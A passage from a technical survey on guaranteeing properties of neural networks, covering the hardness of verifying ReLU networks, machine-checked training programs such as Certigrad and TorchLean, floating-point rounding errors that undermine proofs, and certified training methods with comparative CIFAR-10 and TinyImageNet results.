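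The advantage of built-in symmetry grew with compute on another task, predicting the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), the loss scaled as compute to the power −0.14 for an unconstrained network and −0.40 for the one with the richest equivariant features, so ten times as much compute cut the loss by about 28% and 60% respectively. Adding a penalty for asymmetry to the unconstrained network did not change its exponent, and each training step took about six times as much compute. The largest models in the study fit on a single 40 GB processor.

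AlphaFold 3, a much more prominent system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, nevertheless drops the guarantee. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, found that the system did not need built-in equivariance to rotation and translation, and they left it out to simplify the architecture. They apply random rotations and translations during training instead. AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without built-in equivariance, but its higher accuracy than AlphaFold 2 does not show that removing equivariance helped, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

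*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) lists several later systems that made the same choice, and attributes the trend to simpler code and lower computing costs. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that exactly equivariant models often need careful tuning and can be hard to train at scale. The guarantee thus seems to add engineering work more than it reduces accuracy. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) reports that models without the guarantee can learn the symmetry to high accuracy. However, this learned approximation is not an invariant, because a later update could make it worse.

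Symmetry is also a favourable case because the laws of physics obey it exactly, so building it into a network excludes only wrong answers. A safety specification that conflicts with some of the training data would force the network to fit those data less well, and the experiments on equivariance don't measure that effect.

### Why checking a network is hard

When the architecture does not guarantee a property, a verifier has to establish it for particular weights. Once a verifier fixes which ReLU units pass their input on and which output zero, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly find any violation of a linear specification. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

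Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that no method can avoid this kind of growth on every network unless P = NP. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause (such as "p or q or not r") in a list. It converts each list into a ReLU network and a specification.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives an easy-to-follow version of the construction. Each variable in a 3-SAT formula becomes an input z. The first layer produces one signal that is positive only when z is above ½, for "true", and another that is positive only when z is below ½, for "false". For each clause, the network adds the three signals that would satisfy it and caps the sum at 1. The output is the total over all m clauses. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the output reaches m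 at the corresponding input. Otherwise it never exceeds m − 1. A fast verifier for the specification "the output never exceeds m − 1" would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and proving that none exists is co-NP-complete. Wurm shows that proving a ReLU network is monotone is also co-NP-complete. Writing the weights as exp(v) guarantees monotonicity without any check, though it is hard to verify in an arbitrary network.

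These results describe the worst case. Reluplex, a verifier built by Katz and colleagues, proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU units each, because many units turned out not to matter during the search. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) examined mathematically whether hard cases depend on unlikely coincidences among the weights, by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network. Soltanalian adds that this result does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Their difficulty has to be measured experimentally.

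Checking a whole region of weights exactly is harder still. Verification is easy if the weights are fixed and all activations are linear. But if each weight may lie anywhere in a small interval, the verifier must decide whether some choice of weights and input violates the specification. Wurm proved that, even without ReLU, this is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, because unknown weights in successive layers multiply one another. Methods that certify regions of weights can avoid this difficulty by using sound bounds, but they may reject safe regions.

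### Networks that are easy to verify

A developer who controls training only needs to find one good network that a fast verifier can handle, so the verifier does not have to work on every network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from its hardness proofs and suggests special architectures or training techniques that guarantee efficient verification.

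Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that such networks exist for any continuous function on a bounded region. For any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box of inputs lie within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum over that box.

The function |x| on [−1, 1] illustrates how this is possible. The obvious network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On the whole interval, IBP gives each term the range [0, 1] and returns [0, 2], although the true range is [0, 1]. A better network cuts the height of the graph into N bands. For k = 0, 1, …, N − 1 it computes

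min(1/N, ReLU(x − k/N) + ReLU(−x − k/N))

and adds the results. (A ReLU unit can compute the cap, since min(c, u) = c − ReLU(c − u).) The sum is still |x|, but the cap stops IBP from counting any band more than once. With N = 10, IBP returns exactly [0, 1] on the whole interval, and on any smaller interval its bounds are off by at most 0.05.

IBP's bounds are still not always exact. On [−0.05, 0.05], the true maximum is 0.05 but IBP gives an upper bound of 0.1, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.06. With more bands, the same problem occurs on smaller intervals.

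Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that, for any network that classifies just three points, there is a specification over those points that a classifier could meet but that IBP cannot prove. This is compatible with the approximation theorem, which lets the network be chosen to suit a given tolerance, because here the specification is chosen after the network and can be too fine for it. They also showed that depth matters, giving sets of well-separated points that no network with a single hidden layer can classify with an IBP proof of robustness.

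More precise verifiers reduce the problem. Convex relaxations, for example, replace each ReLU with a convex region that contains its graph, and keep some relations between variables that IBP discards. If max(x, y) is computed as y + ReLU(x − y) with both inputs in [0, 1], the true maximum is 1, but IBP gives an upper bound of 2. The tightest convex region around this ReLU gives ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2 for z between −1 and 1, which lowers the bound to 1.5. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) proves that relaxations of this kind can be exact for more functions of one variable than IBP can. But for some convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions of several variables, no ReLU network makes even the tightest single-unit relaxation exact.

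These limits apply to exact analysis, but a tight enough bound can verify a specification that holds with some margin. The more serious practical problem is that the approximation theorem proves only that a suitable network exists. That network may be enormous, and training with IBP may not find it.

### Safe weights in separate pieces

Even if a good, safe network exists, training that stays within the safe weights may be unable to reach it. This is one form of Kheterpal and Jeannin's worry about requiring safety at every step. For example, suppose the network f(x) = abx, with weights a and b, must satisfy ab ≥ 1, so that its output grows at least as fast as its input. The safe weights form two separate pieces, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any continuous path between them must pass through a = 0, where ab = 0 and the property fails.

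Changing (a, b) to (−a, −b) leaves ab unchanged, so in this case each piece contains a copy of every safe function. Training can therefore reach the best safe function without leaving the piece where it starts.

The outcome changes if the specification requires |ab| ≥ 1, so that the output must respond strongly, in either direction. Suppose the data are fitted by ab = −2 and training starts from (2, 1), where ab = 2. With the loss ½(ab + 2)², safe gradient flow lowers ab to 1 and stops there with a loss of 4.5, although a safe solution with zero loss exists. Symmetry does not help, because the reachable piece contains only functions with positive slope. Small steps cannot cross the gap, but a large enough jump could do so and still pass a check after every update.

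Separate pieces are therefore a problem when the piece containing the starting weights has no good function. Methods that work by construction have the same limitation if the weights depend continuously on unconstrained parameters, because the weights can then cover only one piece. For instance, W = exp(A − Aᵀ) produces every rotation but no reflection.

Extra hidden units remove the obstacle when every weighted average of two safe functions is also safe, as with monotonicity or a requirement that keeps an output within a fixed range. Suppose the current network f uses half of the hidden units, and the other half have outgoing weights of zero. Training can change the idle units' incoming weights to those of another safe network g without affecting the output. It can then gradually reduce f's outgoing weights while raising g's, so that the output is (1 − t)f + tg as t goes from 0 to 1, and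 every network along the way is safe.

Such averaging can break the ACAS Xu property against advising "clear of conflict". The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the property requires at least one other advisory to score lower than "clear of conflict". For example, one safe network might score "clear of conflict", "left" and "right" as 1, 0 and 3, and another as 1, 3 and 0. Their average is 1, 1.5 and 1.5, so the system would advise "clear of conflict". A safe path between the two networks still exists. It adds a large constant to the "clear of conflict" score, changes from one network to the other, and then removes the constant. In the middle of this path, however, the system almost never advises "clear of conflict", even when the sky is empty, so the loss is high and a method that only follows the gradient downhill would be unlikely to take it.

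## Machine-checked training programs and rounding error

The proofs described so far are about formulas, but a program does the training and may not compute them exactly. A sign error in a gradient can cause the network to violate the property even if the proof is correct. Rounding can do the same in a program without bugs, because computers store most real numbers only approximately.

### What a proof about the program covers

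A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a language for writing programs, theorems about them and proofs of those theorems. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so anyone who trusts the kernel needs to read only the theorem and its assumptions.

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, illustrate the method with the function log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer mistakenly writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). A test at x = 0 would miss the mistake, because this formula and the correct one both give ½ there. An attempt to prove the formula correct in Lean stops at the equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which holds only at x = 0. The right side is the correct derivative.

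Proving a training program correct does not prove that the trained network behaves well. A program with perfect gradients can still produce a network that advises "clear of conflict" at the wrong moment because of the data or the loss. A verifier may also be able to prove a network safe even though the program that trained it has bugs. But training changes the weights and not the code, so one proof about the program covers every step of every run.

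### Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues wrote a training system called Certigrad in Lean and proved that its gradients are correct on average. The theorem is about averages because Certigrad handles models that make random choices as they compute. The loss of such a model is an expected value, and the program estimates its gradient from random samples. The theorem is

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇E[cost(g, X)]

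Here g is the model's graph of operations, X stands for the values at its nodes, and cost adds up the loss terms. The program bprop computes gradients by backpropagation, working backwards from the loss.

The theorem requires that the graph is well formed, that the necessary derivatives and integrals exist, and that the order of differentiation and integration can be exchanged. Selsam and colleagues also wrote a procedure that proves these conditions for particular models.

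They assumed the standard rules of calculus as axioms instead of constructing calculus from first principles. This carries some risk, since a single false axiom can make every statement provable. For example, the rule x/x = 1, without the condition that x is not zero, leads to 0 = 1. Their first axioms omitted conditions on integrals. Correcting them added preconditions to the theorem but did not change the program. The proof did expose two errors in the code that stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them.

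To run Certigrad, Selsam and colleagues replaced real numbers with floating-point numbers and used Eigen, an unverified C++ library, for matrix operations. They trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a random code and reconstructs them, on the MNIST handwritten digits. Its encoder and decoder had two layers each. On two processor cores, the loss fell at the same rate as in Google's TensorFlow. Each pass through the data took 7% longer than in TensorFlow, but the proof adds nothing to the running time.

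Certigrad's theorem covers the gradients passed to Adam, the optimiser used in the experiment, but not the weights Adam produces, so it doesn't guarantee that any property of the weights or the network's behaviour stays true during training. Such a theorem can support invariants that depend on correct gradients, such as the constant weight sums of a softmax layer. Guarantees by construction don't need it, because a weight computed as exp(v) is positive even if the gradient is wrong.

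### A bound on the perceptron's mistakes

For a much simpler learner, Murphy, Gray and Stewart (2017), in *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, proved a result about the outcome of training. The perceptron, which dates from 1957, has a single layer and sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of w·x. (A constant extra input of 1 takes care of the bias.) Multiply each training input by its label, +1 or −1, and call the result z. The perceptron is then right about an example when w·z > 0. Whenever it is wrong, it makes the update

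w ← w + z

Suppose the data are linearly separable, so that some weight vector w* gives w*·z ≥ a for every example, with a > 0. Let M be the largest value of ‖z‖². If training starts at w = 0 and k counts the mistakes so far, two statements are always true:

w*·w ≥ ak  and  ‖w‖² ≤ Mk

Both hold at the start, when everything is zero. Each mistake raises w*·w by w*·z, which is at least a. It changes ‖w‖² by 2w·z + ‖z‖², where the first term is at most zero because the perceptron got the example wrong, and the second is at most M. Both statements therefore pass consecution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (w*·w)² ≤ ‖w*‖²‖w‖², combines them:

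a²k² ≤ ‖w*‖²Mk, so k ≤ M‖w*‖²/a²

The length of w must grow at least in proportion to k, the number of mistakes, but at most in proportion to √k, so k is limited.

For example, let the two values of z be (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and take w* = (1, 1). Then a = 1, M = 5 and ‖w*‖² = 2, so the perceptron makes at most ten mistakes. It makes two, moving from (0, 0) to (2, −1) and then to (1, 1). The first update lowers w·z for the second example from 0 to −4, so an update can make the perceptron's behaviour on some examples worse even though both invariants hold throughout.

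The Rocq proof uses no added axioms and holds for any separable dataset and, with slightly different constants, any starting weights. It therefore covers every run on such data, but it guarantees the perceptron's behaviour only at the end of training and only on the training examples. If the data are not separable, the program runs for a preset number of passes and stops. Murphy and colleagues add that the proof does not extend to perceptrons with smooth sigmoid outputs, which may fail to converge.

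Their program avoids rounding by computing with exact fractions. After optimisation, it ran at a speed comparable to a C++ version with the same kind of arithmetic. They also tested a hybrid, in which an ordinary floating-point program searches for the weights and a verified checker confirms that they separate the data. A bug in the search can prevent the hybrid from finding correct weights but cannot make the checker accept wrong ones.

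### Larger systems and cheaper proofs

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) extends machine-checked proofs to a system like those in current use. It is a Lean library modelled on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and can run transformers, convolutional networks and optimisers such as SGD and Adam. George and colleagues proved that backpropagation computes the exact derivative of any well-formed graph, provided that the rule for each operation is correct. For ReLU, the theorem excludes the point 0, where no ordinary derivative exists. They also proved IBP's rules sound for selected operations. However, their summary of verified components doesn't list optimisers, so the proofs stop at the gradient, as Certigrad's did.

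The verified examples are small. In one, a Lean checker confirmed that a linear classifier for 8×8-pixel digits correctly classified 318 of 360 test images and would still do so if each pixel changed by up to 0.02. The classifier was correct on 349 of the unaltered images.

Researchers have formalised the mathematics of optimisers separately from training programs. *OptProver* (2026) builds on Optlib, a Lean library for optimisation theory. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) includes an AI-written Lean proof of the convergence rate of an accelerated gradient method. The proof has 7,384 lines, and Lean's kernel checked it in 155 seconds. Applying such a theorem to a training run requires also proving that the program produces the sequence of weights the theorem describes.

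Other formalisations concern the problem training has to solve. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives Lean proofs of two theorems about the shape of loss functions, and recommends machine-checked proofs for other self-contained results about toy models. *AI4SLT* (2026) formalises tools from statistical learning theory, which studies how well a model's performance on its training data carries over to new data.

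Proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years, but AI is also making them much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes on inputs below 64 MB, within a model of the processor and operating system.

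The total is about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days for a pure mathematics project.

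Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected this change. A language model's mistakes matter little here, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. The hard part then becomes writing the right specification. Existing tests can supply a specification such as "this program does not crash", but a training program that never crashes may still compute the wrong gradient.

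Making proofs easier to write makes a verified training program more realistic, since one proof would cover every run. It helps less with proving how arbitrary networks behave. Proving a specification for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so unless NP equals co-NP, some networks meet specifications that have no short proof, however good the proof-writer is.

### Proved for real numbers, run in floating point

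Proofs about networks usually use real numbers, whereas processors use floating-point formats with a fixed number of digits. Float32, the standard 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only even numbers, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216.

Suppose a unit adds three numbers: 16,777,216, an input x between 0.5 and 1, and −16,777,216. In real arithmetic the result is x, so a verifier can prove that it is at least 0.5. In float32, adding from left to right gives 0.

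Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but much smaller errors can matter when a property only just holds. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding can defeat verification in practice. According to George and colleagues, Jia and Rinard exploited numerical error to refute claims of robustness.

A verifier also rounds its own calculations. It can keep its intervals sound by always rounding lower ends down and upper ends up, but this only ensures that they contain the real-number result. In the example, a verifier that adds the two large numbers first gets exactly 0 and returns the correct bound [0.5, 1], while the deployed unit still outputs 0. In 2025 Szász and co-authors argued that, more generally, a method that is sound for the real-valued network may be unsound for the floating-point network in use.

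One remedy is to prove the specification with a margin larger than the possible rounding error. When a program adds n products in float32, a standard bound on the error is roughly n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For 1,000 products of size at most 1, the error is at most about 0.06, so if the exact sum is at least 0.1, the computed sum is positive. Such worst-case bounds build up over the layers and are often much larger than the actual errors.

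Another remedy is to model the arithmetic exactly. George and colleagues defined float32 bit by bit in Lean and proved that this definition agrees with their rounding rules as long as no number overflows and no operation is invalid. The exact model is very slow, taking about 1,212 seconds for one refinement stage of a small neural controller, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. This approach still assumes that real processors match the model and that the routines that run on graphics processors (GPUs) are correct.

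### Rounding inside the training loop

Each training update starts from the result of the previous one, including its rounding error. Consecution must therefore hold for the rounded update, and whether it does depends on why the property holds.

Properties that rely on exact cancellation usually fail under rounding. In exact arithmetic, SGD conserves the weight sums of a softmax layer because the gradient entries add up to zero. Rounding can make a sum that should be zero come out nonzero. In the common 64-bit format, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Errors like this slowly change the weight sums. They also make orthogonal matrices drift away from orthogonality, in addition to any error from a normalisation procedure that stops after a few steps.

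Properties that rely on order are more robust to rounding. Rounding can make two different numbers equal, but it never reverses their order. A ReLU network with non-negative weights therefore remains monotone in floating point, provided that nothing overflows and the program always adds numbers in the same sequence. A weight computed as exp(v) becomes exactly zero in float32 once v falls below about −104. The network is still monotone with zero weights, but the gradient for v is then also zero, so the weight cannot recover.

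Parallel hardware can violate the condition about order. GPUs divide long sums among many processing units, and George and colleagues note that the order of addition may vary. Suppose a unit adds 16,777,216, 1 and 0.9, starting with the last two, and gets 16,777,218. Raising the last input to 1 then lowers the output to 16,777,216 if the unit adds from left to right.

When the order of arithmetic operations varies, the same code, data and random seed can also produce different weights. A proof of consecution has to cover every order the hardware might use, and a developer who has checked one run cannot assume that a repeat will pass.

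Low precision makes each rounding error larger. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used to train large models, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If an update should raise a weight from 1 to 1.001, the weight stays at 1, however often the update is repeated. The standard error bound for a sum of n products in bfloat16 gives no limit once n reaches 256, so hardware often adds the products in float32.

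Developers commonly keep the weights in float32 and round a copy to bfloat16 for the network's calculations. This rounding can change a weight by up to about 0.4%, so a specification proved for the float32 weights may fail for the copy the network uses. A bound such as "every weight lies between −1 and 1" still holds after rounding, because −1 and 1 are bfloat16 numbers, so rounding cannot move a weight past them.

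## Experiments that put the property into the training objective

Researchers who want a network to have a behavioural property usually change the loss and leave the optimiser as it is. This works with any architecture, as long as the property yields a usable gradient. But a low loss doesn't generally prove that the property holds, so a verifier has to check the network after training.

### From a formula to a loss

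A differentiable logic translates a logical formula into a loss that measures how far the network is from satisfying it. In DL2, which Marc Fischer and co-authors published in 2019, a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), "and" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. These losses are never negative, so a sum is zero only if both parts hold, and a product is zero if either does.

Take the ACAS Xu rule against advising "clear of conflict", and suppose there are only two other advisories, "left" and "right". Since the lowest score wins, one of the two must score no higher than "clear of conflict". (A small margin would rule out ties.) DL2 turns this into

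max(0, s_left − s_clear) × max(0, s_right − s_clear)

If "clear of conflict", "left" and "right" score 1, 3 and 2, the loss is 2 × 1 = 2. A gradient step of size 0.1 taken directly on the scores would change them to 1.3, 2.9 and 1.8 and lower the loss to 0.8. The score for "right" falls twice as far as the score for "left", because "right" is closer to satisfying the rule.

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, add such a term to the ordinary loss L:

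λ L(f(x), y) + (1 − λ) max V(f(x′))

Here V is the translated postcondition, λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and the maximum is taken over all inputs x′ that meet the precondition. The precondition limits each input variable, such as the distance or speed of the other aircraft.

Finding the exact maximum would require a verifier, so Flinkow and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack repeatedly moves x′ in the direction that increases the violation, and moves it back whenever it leaves the allowed region. PGD can miss the worst input, so a penalty of zero does not prove that the property holds. Flinkow and colleagues applied the method to handwritten digits and to the controller of a glider drone.

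The choice of logic affects what the network learns. Gödel logic gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and takes the smaller value for "and". If two statements have values 0.2 and 0.9, the gradient comes only from the first. Product logic multiplies the values, so raising either one raises the result. Flinkow and colleagues cite proofs that no differentiable logic can have every desirable property.

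A more basic risk is that the loss and the verifier use different specifications. Cordeiro and colleagues report this mismatch even for simple robustness properties. For example, a developer might train a network so that small perturbations change its scores by at most 0.1, then try to verify that they never change its answer. If the top two scores for an image are 0.51 and 0.49, the network can meet the training requirement and still change its answer.

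### Adjusting the weight during training

With a fixed λ, the designer has to guess how much weight the property needs. The Lagrangian method adjusts this weight during training. Suppose the requirement is g(θ) ≤ 0, where g measures the violation. The Lagrangian is

L(θ) + μ g(θ), with μ ≥ 0

and training alternates two updates:

θ ← θ − η ∇(L(θ) + μ g(θ))

μ ← max(0, μ + ρ g(θ))

The multiplier μ rises while the network violates the requirement and falls while the network satisfies it with a margin. The learning rate for μ is ρ.

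For example, suppose the loss is ½(w − 2)² and the requirement is w ≤ 1. Training starts from w = 0 and μ = 0, with both learning rates at 0.5. The first update moves w to 1, the second to 1.5 and the third to 1.625. By then μ is large enough to make w decrease, and w falls below 1 at the eighth update. Both w and μ eventually settle at 1, which is the correct solution. Although the starting weight met the requirement, six of the first seven updates produced weights that violated it.

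In 2025 Juan Ramirez and co-authors argued that deep learning should use constraints of this kind instead of fixed penalties, because finding a good penalty weight can take many training runs and a suitable weight may not exist. Jose Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and others also described Cooper, a PyTorch library for training with such constraints.

For example, suppose v measures the violation on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lowest loss the network can reach at violation v is 1 − v². The designer tolerates v up to 0.5, so the best permitted loss is 0.75. With a penalty λv, training minimises 1 − v² + λv. The minimum is at v = 1 if λ is below 1 and at v = 0 if λ is above 1, and no λ puts it at v = 0.5.

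The argument depends on the form of the penalty. If the designer penalises only the excess, λ max(0, v − 0.5), the minimum is at v = 0.5 for every λ above 1.5. DL2 produces penalties of this form, so its users still have to find a large enough weight, but one exists in this example.

The usual objection to constraints is that the theory behind the Lagrangian method relies on convexity, which deep networks lack. In the same example, the two updates have an unstable balance at v = 0.5 and μ = 1. At v = 0.51, v rises at a rate of 0.02 while μ grows at a rate of only 0.01, so v moves further away. A standard remedy adds a term (c/2)(v − 0.5)² to the Lagrangian, which stabilises the balance here if c exceeds 2. For a real network, nobody knows the right c in advance, so the designer must again tune a number.

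### Minimising a bound on the worst case

Certified training replaces the attack with a sound bound. Most experiments concern image classifiers and allow every pixel value to change by up to ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 2/255 is two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. The ideal training loss for an image x with correct class y would be the worst case:

max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x

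The loss at an input found by PGD can only underestimate this maximum. IBP gives an overestimate. For each wrong class i, let mᵢ be IBP's lower bound on the correct class's lead over class i. The IBP loss is

L_IBP = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. If there are two of them, with m = 2 and m = −1, the loss is about 1.35. If L_IBP is below log 2 ≈ 0.69, every mᵢ must be positive, so the loss itself proves that no permitted perturbation changes the answer.

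If the inputs to a linear layer can vary by r on either side of their centre, IBP lets the outputs vary by |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Minimising this loss therefore favours small weights and inactive units, which both restrict what the network can compute.

Adversarial training, which minimises the loss at the inputs PGD finds, restricts the network less but leaves it very hard to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10. It classified 88.7% of the test images correctly and withstood strong attacks on 72.4% at ε = 2/255. Their verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and certified none.

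In 2018 Sven Gowal and co-authors made IBP training work by introducing it gradually. They started with the ordinary loss, then shifted weight to the IBP loss and increased ε from zero over hundreds of passes through the data. In 2020 Huan Zhang and co-authors proposed CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the inner layers and a tighter method called CROWN for the output. Their schedule still moved to pure IBP as training went on.

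### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with tighter bounds can produce worse networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) showed this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, where they trained one convolutional network on MNIST with several kinds of bound. At ε = 0.3, IBP training led to 86.8% certified accuracy and CROWN training to 70.2%, although CROWN gave far tighter bounds on an ordinary network.

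The problem lies in the optimisation. If one bound is always at least as tight as another, then at the best weights for the looser bound, the tighter one certifies every example that the looser one does. A perfect optimiser could therefore never do worse with the tighter bound. Jovanović and colleagues proved this, but in their experiment hBox, a bound strictly tighter than IBP, reached only 83.7%.

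They identify two causes. The first is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN bounds ReLU between two straight lines. The lower line is the input itself if the input's range extends further above zero than below it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x + b) for x in [−1, 1], so that its true minimum is 0 for small b ≥ 0. At b = 0, CROWN uses the line 0 and returns a lower bound of 0, which is exact. At b = 0.01, it uses the line x + b and returns −0.99. The gradient of the bound is zero just before the jump, so it doesn't indicate that the bound is about to loosen. IBP returns 0 in both cases.

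The second cause is sensitivity. Some bounds depend on the weights in a strongly non-linear way, so a gradient describes the loss only very close to the current weights. This probably explains why DeepZ reached only 69.8% even though it has no such jumps.

Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter bounds, but correcting one defect often made another worse. Balauca and colleagues later proposed averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns a jump in the loss into a slope that gradient descent can follow. Mao and colleagues judge that IBP is still the most effective bound for training.

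The more successful response was to keep IBP but reduce its influence. SABR, which Mark Müller and co-authors published in 2023, first runs an attack to find a damaging input. It then applies IBP to a small box around that input instead of the whole permitted region. MTL-IBP, from 2024, mixes the attack loss and the IBP loss:

(1 − α) L_PGD + α L_IBP

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, set the weight α to only 0.004 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and to 0.5 at ε = 8/255.

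Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP minimises a sound bound, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the property holds. The guarantee comes from a slower verifier with tighter bounds, run after training. If its first bounds are inconclusive, the verifier picks a ReLU unit that could be either on or off, treats the two cases separately and repeats the process until it has an answer or runs out of time. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the published certified accuracy of MTL-IBP for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 51.4% with a fast verifier and 63.2% with a slow one.

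Training can also help such verifiers by reducing the number of undecided units. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) penalise a network when its hidden units respond differently to an image and a perturbed copy. They report verification speedups of up to 450% on networks with 0.16 to 2.4 million parameters.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet

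The newest methods use distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher is trained adversarially, so it is accurate and resists attacks but is hard to verify. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, makes the student's last hidden layer resemble the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, in which the student receives the attacked image and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the clean one. An IBP loss keeps the student verifiable.

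Melis and colleagues suggest that the teacher's probabilities make a gentler target than the correct label. The ordinary loss keeps falling however large the correct class's lead becomes. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the student's loss is lowest when the first class leads the second by log 8, or about 2.1.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. The CTBench rows can be compared directly, because Mao and colleagues tuned every method systematically and used the same code and verifier throughout. The last three rows are from 2026 and differ in tuning and verification. All the networks are versions of CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that has about 17 million weights in its CIFAR-10 version.

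| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (CTBench) | 91.3 / – | 91.3 / – | 48.0 / – |
| Adversarial training (CTBench) | 88.7 / about 0 | 78.7 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| IBP (CTBench) | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP (CTBench) | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| SABR (CTBench) | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
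| MTL-IBP (CTBench) | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist (De Palma) | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned (Kaulen and colleagues) | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 32×32-pixel images. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images, so this network classifies only 48% of them correctly even with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, certified training now lowers clean accuracy by about 10 to 12 points at the smaller perturbation and by more than 35 points at 8/255.

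Older published figures are mostly of historical interest, because many came from poorly tuned training. In 2020, CROWN-IBP reached 54.0% certified accuracy and 71.5% clean accuracy at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues raised the same method to 60.9% and 76.3% by searching automatically for better settings, so part of the apparent progress since 2020 came from better tuning.

There has been little progress at 8/255. The best published IBP result in 2021 was 35.0% certified accuracy, less than one point below AD-CERT. A better verifier could raise the certified accuracy of the MTL-IBP network in CTBench from 35.4% to at most 36.0%, because attacks succeed on the remaining 64.0% of images. SortNet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound, has reached 40.4%, which suggests that the limitation lies in ReLU networks or in this way of training them.

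The small differences between the newest methods are also uncertain. When De Palma repeated CC-Dist six times at 2/255, certified accuracy averaged 64.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.2 points. AD-CERT's lead over its rivals is about half a point. When Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT and CC-Dist with identical settings, AD-CERT led by 5.4 points, but those settings came from AD-CERT, and their CC-Dist network fell well short of De Palma's.

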